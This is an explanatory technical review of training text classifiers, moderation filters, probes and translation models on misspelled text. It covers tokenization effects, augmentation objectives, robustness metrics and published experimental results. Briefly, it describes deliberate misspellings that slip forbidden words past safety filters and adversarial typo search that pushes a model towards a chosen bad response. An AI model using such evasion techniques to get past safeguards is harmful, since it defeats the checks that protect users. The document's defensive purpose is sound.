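# Training on typos as a defence for text classifiers and safety-tuned models

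## Typos, tokenizers and training on corrupted text

A text classifier labels pieces of writing, for example as spam or legitimate, or as safe or unsafe. It is trained on labelled examples and usually does well on new text that resembles them. Typing errors reduce that resemblance, so a classifier that handles a sentence correctly may get it wrong when "receive" is misspelled "recieve", an error a person reads past without slowing down. *Misspellings in natural language processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2026) reviews research on the problem since 2009. One of the larger drops listed in the review is a 33 per cent loss of accuracy in text classification for RoBERTa, a language model that many classifiers build on. The review also notes that some commercial language models now resist misspellings well.

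Typos matter for safety because several safeguards depend on reading text correctly. A safety-tuned model is a language model trained to refuse harmful requests. A moderation filter is a separate classifier that labels prompts or replies as safe or unsafe, and a probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). All three must handle accidental typos as well as deliberate misspellings meant to get a forbidden word past a filter.

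The easiest remedy is augmentation, in which developers add corrupted copies of the training inputs to the training data with the original labels. The corruption is usually character noise, meaning typing errors that replace, drop or insert a letter within a word, or swap two neighbouring letters.

### How often people mistype

There is no agreed rate of misspelling, which Sperduti and Moreo attribute to the variety of texts and to disagreement over what counts as a misspelling. The best counts are for web searches. For the *Webis Query Spelling Corpus 2017* (2017), researchers spell-checked 54,772 queries by hand and recorded alternative spellings for 9,171 of them, or 16.7%. Microsoft's own figure for its search engine is about 15% of queries, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Bing* (2021).

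Prompts for language models look similar, though the evidence is thinner. *PromptSet* (2024) covers prompts written by programmers. After a first filtering, a spell-checker flagged 16,989 errors in them. Two authors checked 200 of these by hand and found that only 33% to 40% were real, which extrapolates to a typo in roughly one prompt in eight. The rate may be higher in chat, because programmers can reread a prompt before using it, while people chatting on a phone mostly don't.

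The figures for chat count typos together with grammatical errors. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, ran a grammar checker over 1,000 real chatbot dialogues and got an error rate of 9.17, against 2.06 and 2.95 for users simulated by GPT-4o-mini. The checker also counts grammatical mistakes, so 9.17 is not a typo rate. The comparison still matters for testing safeguards, because machine-written prompts can contain far fewer errors than real ones, although GPT-5.2, playing a generic user, scored 9.91. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, cite an earlier paper's figure of over 40% of real user inputs, which also includes "grammatical noise".

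*How do people type on mobile devices?* (2019) reports an uncorrected error rate of 2.3% among 37,370 volunteers typing on phones. If that is a percentage of characters, as is usual in research on text entry, a 50-character message contains about one error. However, the volunteers were copying set sentences, not writing their own as people do in chat.

### What a typo does to the tokens

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into units called tokens, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each one. Most current models use a subword tokenizer, whose vocabulary contains common words and the fragments that make up the rest. One standard way to build that vocabulary is byte pair encoding. It starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, joins the pair into a new token, and repeats. This produces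 an ordered list of merges, which the tokenizer applies to new text.

Take an invented tokenizer with only seven merges:

1. s + s → ss
2. o + r → or
3. p + a → pa
4. pa + ss → pass
5. w + or → wor
6. wor + d → word
7. pass + word → password

Applied in order to the letters of "password", the seven merges produce one token, `password`. If someone swaps two letters and types "passwrod", merges 1, 3 and 4 still work and give `pass`. Merge 2 fails because it needs an o followed by an r, and merges 5, 6 and 7 fail because they depend on it. The result is five tokens, `pass`, `w`, `r`, `o` and `d`, instead of one. A real vocabulary is thousands of times larger and would probably join some of the leftover letters, perhaps into `rod`, but the typo would still not produce the token `password`.

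`password` appeared as a single token many times in the training data, and the model learned a good deal about it. `pass` followed by those fragments appeared rarely or never, so the model has to interpret the misspelled word from its pieces and the surrounding sentence.

David and colleagues distinguish typos that replace one token with another, leaving the token count unchanged, from typos that change how the word is split into tokens, such as an inserted letter or a missing space. In both cases, the model receives something other than the token it learned from. Models that read raw bytes avoid the re-splitting.

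### The augmentation recipe

The procedure is short.

1. Choose the error types, for example replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key, dropping a letter, inserting one, or swapping two.
2. Set the corruption rate, the probability that any given word or character receives an error.
3. Set λ, the share of training examples that will be corrupted copies.
4. Make each copy by taking a clean example, applying random errors at the chosen rate, and keeping the original label.
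5. Train on the mixture of clean and corrupted examples in the usual way.

Developers handle the first three steps differently. Sperduti and Moreo describe a 2019 translation experiment by Karpukhin and colleagues, who used deletion, insertion, substitution and swapping on 40 per cent of the training instances. David and colleagues, who were training a probe, gave each family of errors (typos, capitalisation, final punctuation) a 0.5 probability of occurring in every training sample and required at least one. They wanted random combinations because nobody can predict which combination a user will produce.

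Step 4 needs a typo generator. Namysl and colleagues proposed a neat one in 2020, which Sperduti and Moreo describe. It inserts a placeholder before every letter of a word and after the last, then picks a few positions at random and replaces the character at each with a draw from a table of probabilities. Replacing a placeholder with a letter adds a letter ("spell" becomes "smpell"), replacing a letter with a placeholder removes one ("spel"), and replacing a letter with another letter makes a substitution. Deleting the remaining placeholders leaves the misspelled word. Basing the probabilities on counts of real mistakes would make the errors more realistic.

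Keeping the original label after adding a typo assumes that the typo doesn't change the meaning. That is usually true, but replacing one letter can turn "now" into "not", and "this is not safe to eat" needs a different label from "this is now safe to eat". David and colleagues tested something close to this assumption by having a language model judge 594 pairs of responses, one to a clean prompt and one to its corrupted version. In 94.6% of pairs, the judge found that the responding model had understood both prompts as the same request. Some of those prompts had typos in about half their content words, so the assumption looks fairly safe for lighter corruption.

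In symbols, training looks for the model parameters θ that minimise

$$L(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim T(x)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),y)\big]$$

Here x is an input and y its label, f is the model, ℓ is the loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse), and T(x) is the random process that turns x into a corrupted copy x̃. The objective is (1 − λ) times the loss on clean inputs plus λ times the expected loss on corrupted ones. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and using one corrupted copy for every clean example gives λ = 1/2. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.10 on clean text and 0.70 on corrupted text. At λ = 1/2 the total is 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.40. Nearly all the loss that training can still remove is in the second term, so the model learns mostly from the corrupted text.

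Computing the expectation over T(x) exactly is infeasible because even a short sentence has an enormous number of possible misspellings. Training instead estimates it from a sample of misspelled copies. Generating new copies on each pass through the data covers more misspellings than reusing one fixed set.

Training on typos adds no computation when the model runs, because it changes only the values of the parameters. The tokenizer, the size of the network and the number of computations per token stay the same, and the user's text needs no extra processing before it reaches the model. The extra work comes earlier, in choosing the errors and training on more examples. Sperduti and Moreo add that augmentation typically over-represents some kinds of misspelling compared with what the model will later encounter.

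### Random, natural and opponent-chosen typos

A model's score on text with typos means little unless the reader knows how the typos were produced. Some generators pick positions and letters at random. *How Important is ‘Perfect’ English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) uses uniformly random errors as a control, alongside generators that imitate the documented mistakes of native speakers and learners, such as confusing particular letters.

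Natural typos are the ones real people make. Sperduti and Moreo use "natural" only for errors that remain in the text where they were typed, and call real misspellings that researchers insert into clean text "hybrid". Experimenters often use hybrid typos because they can then compare a sentence with its misspelled version. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) uses 9,370 English typos from Wikipedia's edit history, found by looking for word pairs that differ by a single-character edit. The benchmark *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses Wikipedia's list of common misspellings and, with a set probability, replaces each listed word with one of its common misspellings. Such lists omit one-off typos that nobody has recorded.

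Opponent-chosen typos may look just as innocent. The difference is selection. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024) restricts its attack to slips that users commonly make, such as hitting an adjacent key or typing extra spaces, and then tries candidates round after round, keeping those that push the model furthest towards a chosen bad response. The right score for this situation is worst-case accuracy, the share of inputs a model gets right under every allowed misspelling. It can be far below the average. If a sentence has 100 possible misspellings and a classifier gets each one right with probability 0.99, a random typo fools it 1% of the time, but the chance that all 100 are harmless is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%. (That treats the failures as independent, which they won't be, so the true figure would usually be higher.)

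Developers can select typos in the same way during training, which is called adversarial training. It shifts the second term of the objective from average corruptions towards harmful ones.

### Other remedies

Augmentation has three alternatives. A spelling corrector can clean the text before the model reads it, but this adds a step for every input and risks "correcting" a dialect word or a deliberate spelling. A different tokenizer or model, such as a byte-level model, can make the input less sensitive to spelling. A probe can also be applied at a different point in the text, either a few tokens after the typo or across many tokens.

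### Measuring what a defence restores

The same arithmetic applies to all of these. Before any defence, the model has a clean score, C₀, on the original inputs and a noisy score, N₀, on their corrupted copies. C₁ and N₁ are the same scores after the defence.

- Typo gap = C₀ − N₀
- Recovered share = (N₁ − N₀) / (C₀ − N₀)
- Residual gap = C₁ − N₁

Suppose a classifier scores 96 on clean text and 84 on the same text with typos, a typo gap of 12 points. After augmentation, the noisy score rises to 92. This recovers 8 of the 12 points, so the recovered share is 67%. If the clean score is still 96, the residual gap is 4 points, which is the remaining third of the original gap, so the two measures agree.

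They differ when the defence also changes the clean score. All the rows below start from the same undefended classifier, which scores 96 on clean text and 84 on noisy text.

| What happens | Clean after | Noisy after | Recovered share | Residual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score unchanged | 96 | 92 | 67% | 4 |
| Clean score falls | 93 | 92 | 67% | 1 |
| Clean score rises | 98 | 92 | 67% | 6 |
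| Clean score collapses, typos as harmful as before | 85 | 84 | 0% | 1 |

The last row is the one to watch for. A residual gap of one point sounds like a nearly complete cure, but this defence did nothing for misspelled text and ruined the model on clean text. A little algebra shows how it happens:

$$C_1 - N_1 = (1 - \text{recovered share}) \times (C_0 - N_0) + (C_1 - C_0)$$

For a given score on corrupted text, the residual gap rises or falls by the same amount as the clean score. This makes a defence that improves both scores look worse than it is.

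In one real case, David and colleagues moved a probe's reading point and increased the share of malicious prompts it caught, at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless ones, from 97.4% to 99.26% on clean text and from 85.4% to 98.65% on text with typos. They describe this as closing 95% of the gap, because the difference between clean and noisy text shrank from 12.0 points to 0.6. By the formula above, the recovered share is 13.25 / 12.0, or about 110%, because the probe now does better on misspelled prompts than it used to do on clean ones. Both percentages are correct, but a reader can't work out one from the other without the clean scores.

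The recovered share is less reliable when the typo gap is small, because it is calculated by dividing by that gap. An error of half a point in the noisy score, which is five inputs on a test set of 1,000, shifts the recovered share by about 4 percentage points when the gap is 12 points and by 50 when the gap is one point.

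## Why training on typos helps and why some loss remains

### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

The standard mathematical account of augmentation comes from work on networks whose inputs are numbers, such as pixel brightness. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that adding a little random noise to such inputs during training has the same effect as training on clean inputs with an extra penalty on the network's sensitivity to its input.

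The case of one input and one output is enough to see why. Let y(x) be the network's output for input x, let t be the target, and let the loss be ½(y(x) − t)². Training adds a random number ξ to x, with mean zero and variance η². If ξ is small, a Taylor expansion approximates the new output from the slope y′ and the curvature y″ at x:

$$y(x+\xi) \approx y(x) + \xi\,y'(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\xi^2\,y''(x)$$

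Now put this into the loss and average over the noise. Terms with a single ξ average to zero, and ξ² averages to η², which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\tfrac{1}{2}(y(x+\xi)-t)^2\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(y-t)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\big[(y')^2 + (y-t)\,y''\big]$$

The curvature term is negligible by the end of training. With plenty of data, a flexible enough network outputs the average target for each x, to within an error of order η². So y − t averages to order η², and the curvature term, which multiplies this average by η², is of order η⁴. (Bishop prints the term with an extra factor of ½, which makes no difference because the term is negligible.) This leaves the ordinary loss plus a penalty of ½η²(y′)². With many inputs, the penalty sums the squared slopes over all of them.

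Suppose two networks fit the training points equally well, but near those points one has a slope y′ of 1 and the other a slope of 10. With noise of standard deviation η = 0.1, the penalty ½η²(y′)² is 0.005 for the first network and 0.5 for the second. Training with noise therefore favours the flatter network, whose output also changes less when a new input is slightly off. If only a share λ of the training examples carries noise, the penalty shrinks to ½λη²(y′)².

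Classifiers usually train on a different loss, cross-entropy, and output a probability y. For that loss, Bishop's result divides the squared slope by y(1 − y). When a logistic function converts a raw score a into y, the penalty becomes ½η² y(1 − y)(a′)². The factor y(1 − y) is 0.25 when y is 0.5 and about 0.01 when y is 0.99, so training with noise mostly flattens the score where the classifier is undecided. For a moderation filter, those are the borderline prompts, where a small shift is most likely to change the verdict.

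### Why a typo breaks the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the noise is small, has mean zero and is uncorrelated between inputs. Typos violate all three assumptions. The swap in "passwrod" turned one token into five, which changed the length of the input and altered several neighbouring tokens together. The noise doesn't average to zero either, because typos turn common tokens into rare fragments far more often than the reverse. Developers also can't shrink the noise until the approximation holds, because a letter is either swapped or not. Lowering the corruption rate makes typos rarer but not smaller.

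*A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (Dao, Gu and colleagues, 2018) replaces the slope with a quantity that also exists for typos, the variance of the classifier's output across corrupted copies of an input. The analysis allows any random process that creates such copies, and it studies a classifier that computes a weighted sum of fixed features. It finds that augmentation has roughly two effects. The classifier learns from the average features of all the corrupted copies, and training penalises the variance of its output across them.

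For squared error, a textbook identity gives a similar split exactly, however violent the corruption. Writing f for the model's output, x̃ for a corrupted copy and y now for the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(\tilde{x})-y)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[f(\tilde{x})]-y\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big[f(\tilde{x})\big]$$

Suppose a filter should output 1 for a harmful prompt but outputs 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 for four misspelled copies. The average is 0.6, which is 0.4 below the target, and squaring that gap gives 0.16. Adding the variance of the scores, 0.065, gives a mean squared error of 0.225. Training can reduce this error by raising all the scores or by pulling them closer together.

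For other losses the split is approximate, and Dao and colleagues assume "local" corruptions, which barely change the features. Whether a typo is local depends on the features. If they are fixed, as in a linear probe on a frozen language model, the classifier can only become steadier by relying on features that typos don't affect. If typos disturb every feature that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, the classifier has to lose some accuracy on clean text to become steadier. Training the whole network is less restrictive because it can also change the features.

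Augmentation also seems to help more with some corruptions than with others. *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (2021) compared how easily models learned to recognise different corruptions with how much augmentation helped. On three datasets, the corruptions that were easiest to recognise did the most damage before augmentation and showed the largest improvement after it. The paper argues that the larger initial damage doesn't fully explain the larger improvement. If the pattern holds for typos, augmentation should help more with typos that leave odd fragments than with those that happen to spell another ordinary word.

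### How far a typo moves the tokens

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how much typos change a text's tokens. They counted the fewest token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the clean sequence into the corrupted one, then divided by the length of the clean sequence. This token-edit distance was between 0.66 and 0.86 across five tokenizers when they replaced 10% of the characters at random, but only 0.09 to 0.11 when they deleted 10% of the words. The typos therefore changed the tokens 6 to 10 times as much as the deletions did, though this ratio falls towards 4 at higher corruption rates.

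The paper describes the resulting range, 4 to 10 times, as the effect of a single character substitution, which overstates it because the comparison is between equal rates. At a 10% rate, ten five-letter words would have either five changed letters or one deleted word. Tao and colleagues report that each changed character moves 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and each deleted word 1.0 to 1.7. One wrong letter therefore disturbs the token sequence more than losing the whole word, but by a factor closer to two or three. A 10% character rate is also severe, about four times the 2.3% error rate for phone typing, if that figure counts characters.

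Models that share a tokenizer degrade more similarly under noise. Tao and colleagues tested nine sentence-embedding models, which turn sentences into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. They measured what fraction of its clean score each model kept as the noise increased, then expressed the standard deviation across models as a percentage of the mean. This spread was 2.2% when they deleted words and 14.2% when they replaced characters. Within two groups of models with a common tokenizer, the spread for replaced characters fell to 5.6% and 8.6%. However, the groups are small, and the only two models that use the MiniLM design are two sizes of one model, so similar training may explain part of their agreement. For 18 large language models, measured by the shift in the predicted next token, the spread was 2.0% for deleted words and 4.8% for replaced characters.

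*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison, using 14 language models trained with the same architecture, data sources and starting values but different tokenizers. On English questions with noise (typos, scanning errors, spacing errors and lookalike characters), the models lost between 10% and 19% of their clean accuracy, so the choice of tokenizer alone nearly doubled the loss. Small differences between tokenizers mean little, because the benchmark has only 40 general-knowledge questions in English, each in several altered versions.

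Tao and colleagues also varied the token disturbance while keeping the share of corrupted characters fixed, by corrupting contiguous blocks of different lengths. Twelve scattered letters can damage twelve words, whereas one block of twelve damages two or three. As the blocks grew from one character to twelve, the token-edit distance fell from 0.73 to 0.36 and the spread between the embedding models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. This is good evidence that re-splitting makes models respond differently from one another. It is weaker evidence about how much re-splitting lowers performance, because the spread between models is not their average loss, and longer blocks also leave more words untouched.

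Token distance doesn't explain everything, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge. At equal token-edit distance, a word edit moved a sentence's representation about three times as far as a character edit, probably because the fragments of a misspelled word still carry some of the meaning that is lost when a word is deleted. Token distance alone also can't rank models by robustness. In their tables, the embedding model built on T5 had the most disturbed tokens, with a distance of 0.86, yet its score fell more slowly under character noise than that of any of the other eight models.

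### Counting the misspellings

Augmentation can show a model only a few of the possible misspellings. A word of n letters has n possible deletions, n − 1 swaps of neighbouring letters, 25n substitutions and 26(n + 1) insertions. For eight letters, that makes 8 + 7 + 200 + 234 = 449. A few of these produce the same string, as when an "s" is added just before or just after an existing "s". Norvig (2007), in *How to Write a Spelling Corrector*, used a program to count the different results for the eight-letter string "somthing" and got 442, including the unchanged string, so 441 are real changes.

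An eight-letter word has about 441 single-edit misspellings, so a sentence of ten such words with one typo in each has about 441¹⁰ versions, or roughly 3 × 10²⁶. Allowing two edits per word gives far more. Norvig's program found 90,902 strings within two edits of the nine-letter "something", and an eight-letter word would have somewhat fewer, perhaps 70,000.

The table shows the expected share of a word's misspellings that appear at least once in training, assuming all misspellings are equally likely.

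| Misspelled copies of the word in training | Share of 441 single-edit forms seen | Share of 70,000 double-edit forms seen |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 13% |

Training can cover most single typos in common words. For rare words and double typos, the model has to generalise from misspellings it has seen to ones it hasn't. It can do this partly because different misspellings often share fragments.

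Real typo generators don't make every misspelling equally likely. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) gave all four error types the same probability. An eight-letter word has 8 possible deletions and 234 possible insertions, so each deletion comes up about 29 times as often as each insertion.

People's mistakes vary less than the raw count suggests. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* that most misspellings involve a single-letter change. In Norvig's two test sets, only 26 of 670 misspellings needed more than two edits to correct. An opponent, however, has no reason to use only common mistakes.

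Poor coverage should be easy to detect. If it causes the remaining loss, an augmented model will do better on misspellings in its training data than on new ones of the same type, and the difference will shrink as developers add more misspelled copies of the training examples.

### Where the remaining loss could come from

Training on typos rarely recovers all the performance lost to them. There are four possible reasons why some loss remains even when the training data covers typos well, and each would lead to a different result when an experimenter changes one factor.

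| Possible source | Test | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Error types absent from training | Score each error type separately, then add the missing types to training | Most of the gap comes from the missing types, and it shrinks after the addition |
| Information destroyed by the typo | Have people label the misspelled text without seeing the original | People make the same mistakes as the model |
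| Limited capacity | Train a larger model with the same tokenizer, data and typos | The gap shrinks on error types that were already in training |
| A representation that stays unstable | Keep the model's size and training, and change the tokenizer | The gap shrinks although the model is no larger |

The most direct evidence concerns error types missing from training. Karpukhin and colleagues translated German into English and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. The score was 34.20 on clean text and 12.49 at their highest rate of natural misspellings. Training on all four types of synthetic error raised the score on misspelled text to 23.34, recovering 50% of the loss. Training without deletions recovered only 11%, while training without swaps recovered 49%. They saw no clear gain on Reddit posts, where spellings such as "catho" for the French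 "catholique" are several edits from the standard form. Their model built each word's representation from its characters, so the figures may differ for models with subword tokenizers.

Typos can destroy information, which limits the accuracy of any model. If the same text can come from two originals with different labels, the best achievable accuracy on that text is the probability of the more likely label. Suppose the writer of "this is not safe to eat" meant "not" nine times out of ten and mistyped "now" the tenth time. Even the best possible classifier would be wrong about that sentence 10% of the time.

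This is probably rarer than the number of ambiguous typos suggests. Jurafsky and Martin cite estimates that 25% to 40% of spelling errors produce valid English words, but the surrounding text often shows which word was intended. They give the example of "acress", a non-word that could stand for several words. Spelling and word frequency alone slightly favour "across" over "actress", but a simple language model that also uses the neighbouring words, "versatile" and "whose", favours "actress" by about 210 to 1. People taking the labelling test therefore need to see the whole text, which the model also receives.

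The evidence on capacity is mixed. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters with the same tokenizer. Averaged over all kinds of altered text in their benchmark, the models lost 26%, 26% and 22% of their clean accuracy. Robustness hardly changed with size for most kinds, but noise was an exception, so capacity may still matter. Tao and colleagues found the opposite tendency in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. With 10% of characters replaced, the predictions of the 72-billion-parameter model shifted more than those of the 3-billion one (0.362 against 0.306, on a scale where 0 means no change). A shifted prediction isn't necessarily wrong, so the two results can both be true. Neither experiment trained models of different sizes on typos, which a test of capacity's role would require.

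An unstable representation is the remaining explanation for the loss when the training data included the error type, people can still read the text and extra parameters don't help. Each typo changes the model's internal activations so much that the classifier can't find a boundary that works for both the clean and misspelled text. The tokenizer comparison by Altıntaş and colleagues makes this plausible. The model that lost least on noisy English used TokenMonster, a tokenizer that limits how many token sequences can stand for the same word, and they suspect this consistency is the reason. The byte-level model lost 14% on noisy English, close to the average of 15%, so reading bytes did not by itself produce the same advantage.

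The test takes a lot of compute because changing the tokenizer usually means training a new model. Comparing the activations for clean and misspelled versions of the same text takes much less compute, but the results are harder to interpret because activations should change when a typo changes the meaning. The informative cases are texts that people still read correctly and the model gets wrong. Even in those cases, capacity and representation are hard to separate completely, since a larger model may have enough layers to reconstruct a word that the tokenizer has split up.

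## Experiments with random and naturally occurring typos

Researchers usually test augmentation by training one model on clean text and another on text with added errors, then scoring both on a clean test set and a misspelled copy of it. The misspellings are randomly generated or taken from real writers, not chosen to defeat the model. According to Sperduti and Moreo, machine translation was the most active field for this research between 2017 and 2022. Typos usually harm translation more than classification, because a translation model has to render every word, while a classifier can often reach the right label from the words that remain.

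### One kind of error at a time

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) translated TED talks into English from French, German and Czech. The model they retrained builds each word's representation from its characters. They corrupted the source text by swapping two neighbouring letters inside a word, scrambling all its letters, replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, or substituting a real misspelling from Wikipedia's edit history or learners' writing. They call this last kind natural, although it is hybrid in Sperduti and Moreo's terms.

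The corruption was severe. Keyboard errors appeared in every word, and natural misspellings replaced every word for which one had been recorded, about 40% of the French text. The French model's BLEU score fell from 42.54 to 8.26 with keyboard errors and to 17.42 with natural misspellings.

Belinkov and Bisk then trained new models on corrupted text and tested each one on every kind of error. The table gives the share of lost BLEU points that each model recovered for French, calculated from their reported scores. For example, training on keyboard errors raised the score on those errors from 8.26 to 38.88, recovering 30.62 of the 34.28 lost points, or 89%. A negative share means the training made the model worse on that kind of error.

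| Errors in training | Clean BLEU | Swaps | Scrambled words | Keyboard errors | Natural misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.54 | – | – | – | – |
| Swaps | 39.01 | 100% | 2% | −10% | −4% |
| Scrambled words | 39.53 | 90% | 93% | −15% | −3% |
| Keyboard errors | 38.49 | 0% | −2% | 89% | −2% |
| Natural misspellings | 28.77 | 6% | −2% | −5% | 74% |
| Scrambled + keyboard | 39.23 | 88% | 92% | 87% | 5% |
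| Scrambled + keyboard + natural | 36.97 | 82% | 86% | 79% | 57% |

Each model handled the errors it had trained on well and most others badly. The only useful transfer was that training on scrambled words helped with swaps, and the reverse didn't hold. Synthetic noise didn't help much with natural misspellings. Training on scrambled words and keyboard errors together recovered 5% in French, 8% in German and −9% in Czech.

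The 74% for natural misspellings is less impressive than it looks, because the score largely measures recall of errors seen in training. Belinkov and Bisk drew the training and test misspellings from the same French error list, which has an average of 2.7 misspellings per word. They found that about as many test words were missing from the training data as in the clean condition, so most of the test misspellings had already appeared in training.

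That model also lost nearly 14 BLEU points on clean text. A likely reason is that Belinkov and Bisk replaced the training text with its corrupted version and kept no clean copy (λ = 1 in the training objective), so any word with a recorded misspelling always appeared misspelled.

To find out why the synthetic errors didn't help, they read about 40 of the German misspellings. Around a third were phonetic ("Trozdem" for "Trotzdem") and another third had missing letters. None of their synthetic generators dropped letters.

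### Adding deletions and insertions

Karpukhin and colleagues returned to the same translation benchmark in 2019 and added random deletions and insertions to the substitutions and swaps. They also kept most of the text clean. Each word had a 60% chance of staying as it was and a 10% chance of each type of error, with new errors on every pass through the data. (The 40 per cent that Sperduti and Moreo give is therefore a share of words, not of sentences, and a ten-word sentence escapes untouched only 0.6% of the time.)

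This time the training transferred to natural misspellings. The models' training data contained none, yet they recovered part of the loss in eight of nine tests. The recovered shares below are calculated from the paper's BLEU scores, with the proportion of misspelled test words in brackets. For example, in the French test with the most misspellings, the score fell from 39.61 to 11.48 and noise training raised it to 19.43, recovering 7.95 of the 28.13 points lost.

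| Source language | Clean BLEU, before and after | Light noise | Moderate noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 34.20, 33.53 | 15% (2.4%) | 54% (9.7%) | 50% (39.4%) |
| French | 39.61, 39.94 | 51% (3.3%) | 39% (13.5%) | 28% (53.7%) |
| Czech | 27.48, 27.09 | −14% (1.6%) | 19% (6.1%) | 21% (24.5%) |

The clean scores barely changed, which addresses one of the objections to the earlier method. The shares for light noise are unreliable because the typo gaps are only 0.85 to 2.27 points. In German, the gain of 0.22 points on lightly misspelled text was smaller than the loss of 0.67 on clean text, so a developer who expects few typos might reasonably decide against training on them.

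Karpukhin and colleagues also tested each error type separately on the heavily misspelled German text. Deletions alone recovered 23% of the loss, insertions 12% and swaps 7%, while substitutions made things slightly worse (−2%). They then removed one type at a time from the full mixture. Removing deletions did by far the most damage, and removing insertions cut the recovered share from 50% to 29%. Although substitutions didn't help alone, removing them lowered the share to 36%. The amount of noise may partly explain this, because a model trained on a single error type saw only 10% of its words corrupted, compared with 40% for all four.

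Their explanation is that deletions and insertions shift the remaining letters, which forces the part of the model that reads characters to rely less on exact positions. The experiment also differed from the earlier one in other ways, including a newer translation architecture and a training set that kept some clean words. But without deletions the German model recovered only 11%, close to the 8% that Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic errors achieved in the same language, so the lack of deletions is a convincing explanation for most of the earlier failure.

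Training on typos brought no clear gain on Reddit posts. The score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 when translating English into French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 in the other direction. Nobody had corrected the posts, so there is no clean version to show how much the typos lowered the scores. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that the posts contain few spelling errors. They are hard to translate because of slang, new names, borrowed words and emoticons, which random letter changes don't imitate.

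### Errors left where users made them

A fairer test of transfer needs text that people typed for their own purposes, together with a corrected version. For *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) assembled 2,223 such sentences in Czech from users of reverso.net, with manual corrections and English translations. They trained on synthetic noise, which they made realistic by estimating the probability of each type of error from corrected writing, such as learners' essays.

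The model trained on clean text scored 50.9 BLEU on the corrected sentences and 43.3 on the sentences as typed. Noise training raised the score on the sentences as typed to 47.0, recovering 3.7 of the 7.6 points lost (49%), and lowered the score on the corrected sentences by only 0.4. This is the best evidence that synthetic errors can prepare a model for natural ones, because the test errors were in the sentences where users had made them. However, the result doesn't isolate the effect of typos, because both the synthetic and the natural errors also included mistakes in accents, capitals, punctuation and grammar.

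Náplava and colleagues also varied the error rate in the training text of a model that analyses Czech grammar, and found that the best rate was close to the one in the test text. Across their tasks, the model trained on clean text did better until errors affected a low percentage of words, at most about 5%. They conclude that the amount of noise matters far more than the mixture of error types. This conclusion is about how much errors harm a model trained on clean text, not which errors are good to train on, so it does not contradict the importance of deletions.

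### Dialogue systems

In the main early experiment on classifiers, *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise*, Krone, Sengupta and Mansour (2021) at Amazon fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to do intent classification and slot labelling together. Intent classification identifies what the user wants, such as booking a flight. Slot labelling marks the words that give the details, such as the destination. They used two public datasets, ATIS (questions about air travel) and Snips (requests to a voice assistant).

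They tested six kinds of noise. Trained annotators wrote four of them: abbreviations, synonyms, paraphrases and morphological variants ("start booking" for "book"). A program made the other two by putting text in capitals and by misspelling 15% of words using a public collection of human errors. For each kind, they added automatically generated examples of that noise to the training data.

On average, noise lowered intent accuracy by 13.5 points and the slot-labelling F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong labels, by 18.9. Augmentation recovered 11.5 and 17.3 of those points, or 85% and 92% of the losses.

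Those averages reveal very little about typos. They give equal weight to twelve conditions, six kinds of noise on two datasets, and text in capitals supplies 73% of the total gain in intent accuracy. Adding synonyms on ATIS brings that to 96%, whereas misspellings account for less than 1%. BERT's tokenizer breaks a capitalised word into small pieces, and on Snips this reduced intent accuracy from 99.0% to 23.3%. Augmentation then had an enormous loss to repair. The individual conditions are more useful:

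| Noise, task and dataset | Clean before | Noisy before | Noisy after | Recovered share | Residual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings, slots, ATIS | 95.6 | 87.0 | 94.3 | 85% | 1.2 |
| Misspellings, slots, Snips | 96.3 | 91.2 | 95.3 | 80% | 1.1 |
| Misspellings, intent, ATIS | 98.8 | 97.3 | 97.8 | 33% | 0.9 |
| Abbreviations, intent, ATIS | 96.0 | 86.5 | 88.9 | 25% | 7.7 |
| Synonyms, intent, ATIS | 96.9 | 57.6 | 90.4 | 83% | 6.8 |
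| Paraphrases, intent, ATIS | 97.1 | 90.9 | 90.5 | −6% | 6.6 |
| Morphological variants, slots, Snips | 95.8 | 85.2 | 88.8 | 34% | 8.4 |

Training on misspellings worked well. The training errors came from a statistical generator and the test errors from people, so this is another case of transfer. Training recovered a larger share of the lost performance than it did in translation, but this test was easier because only 15% of words had errors. Misspellings harmed slot labelling more than intent classification, presumably because the model has to label the misspelled word itself, while the intent is usually clear from the rest of the sentence.

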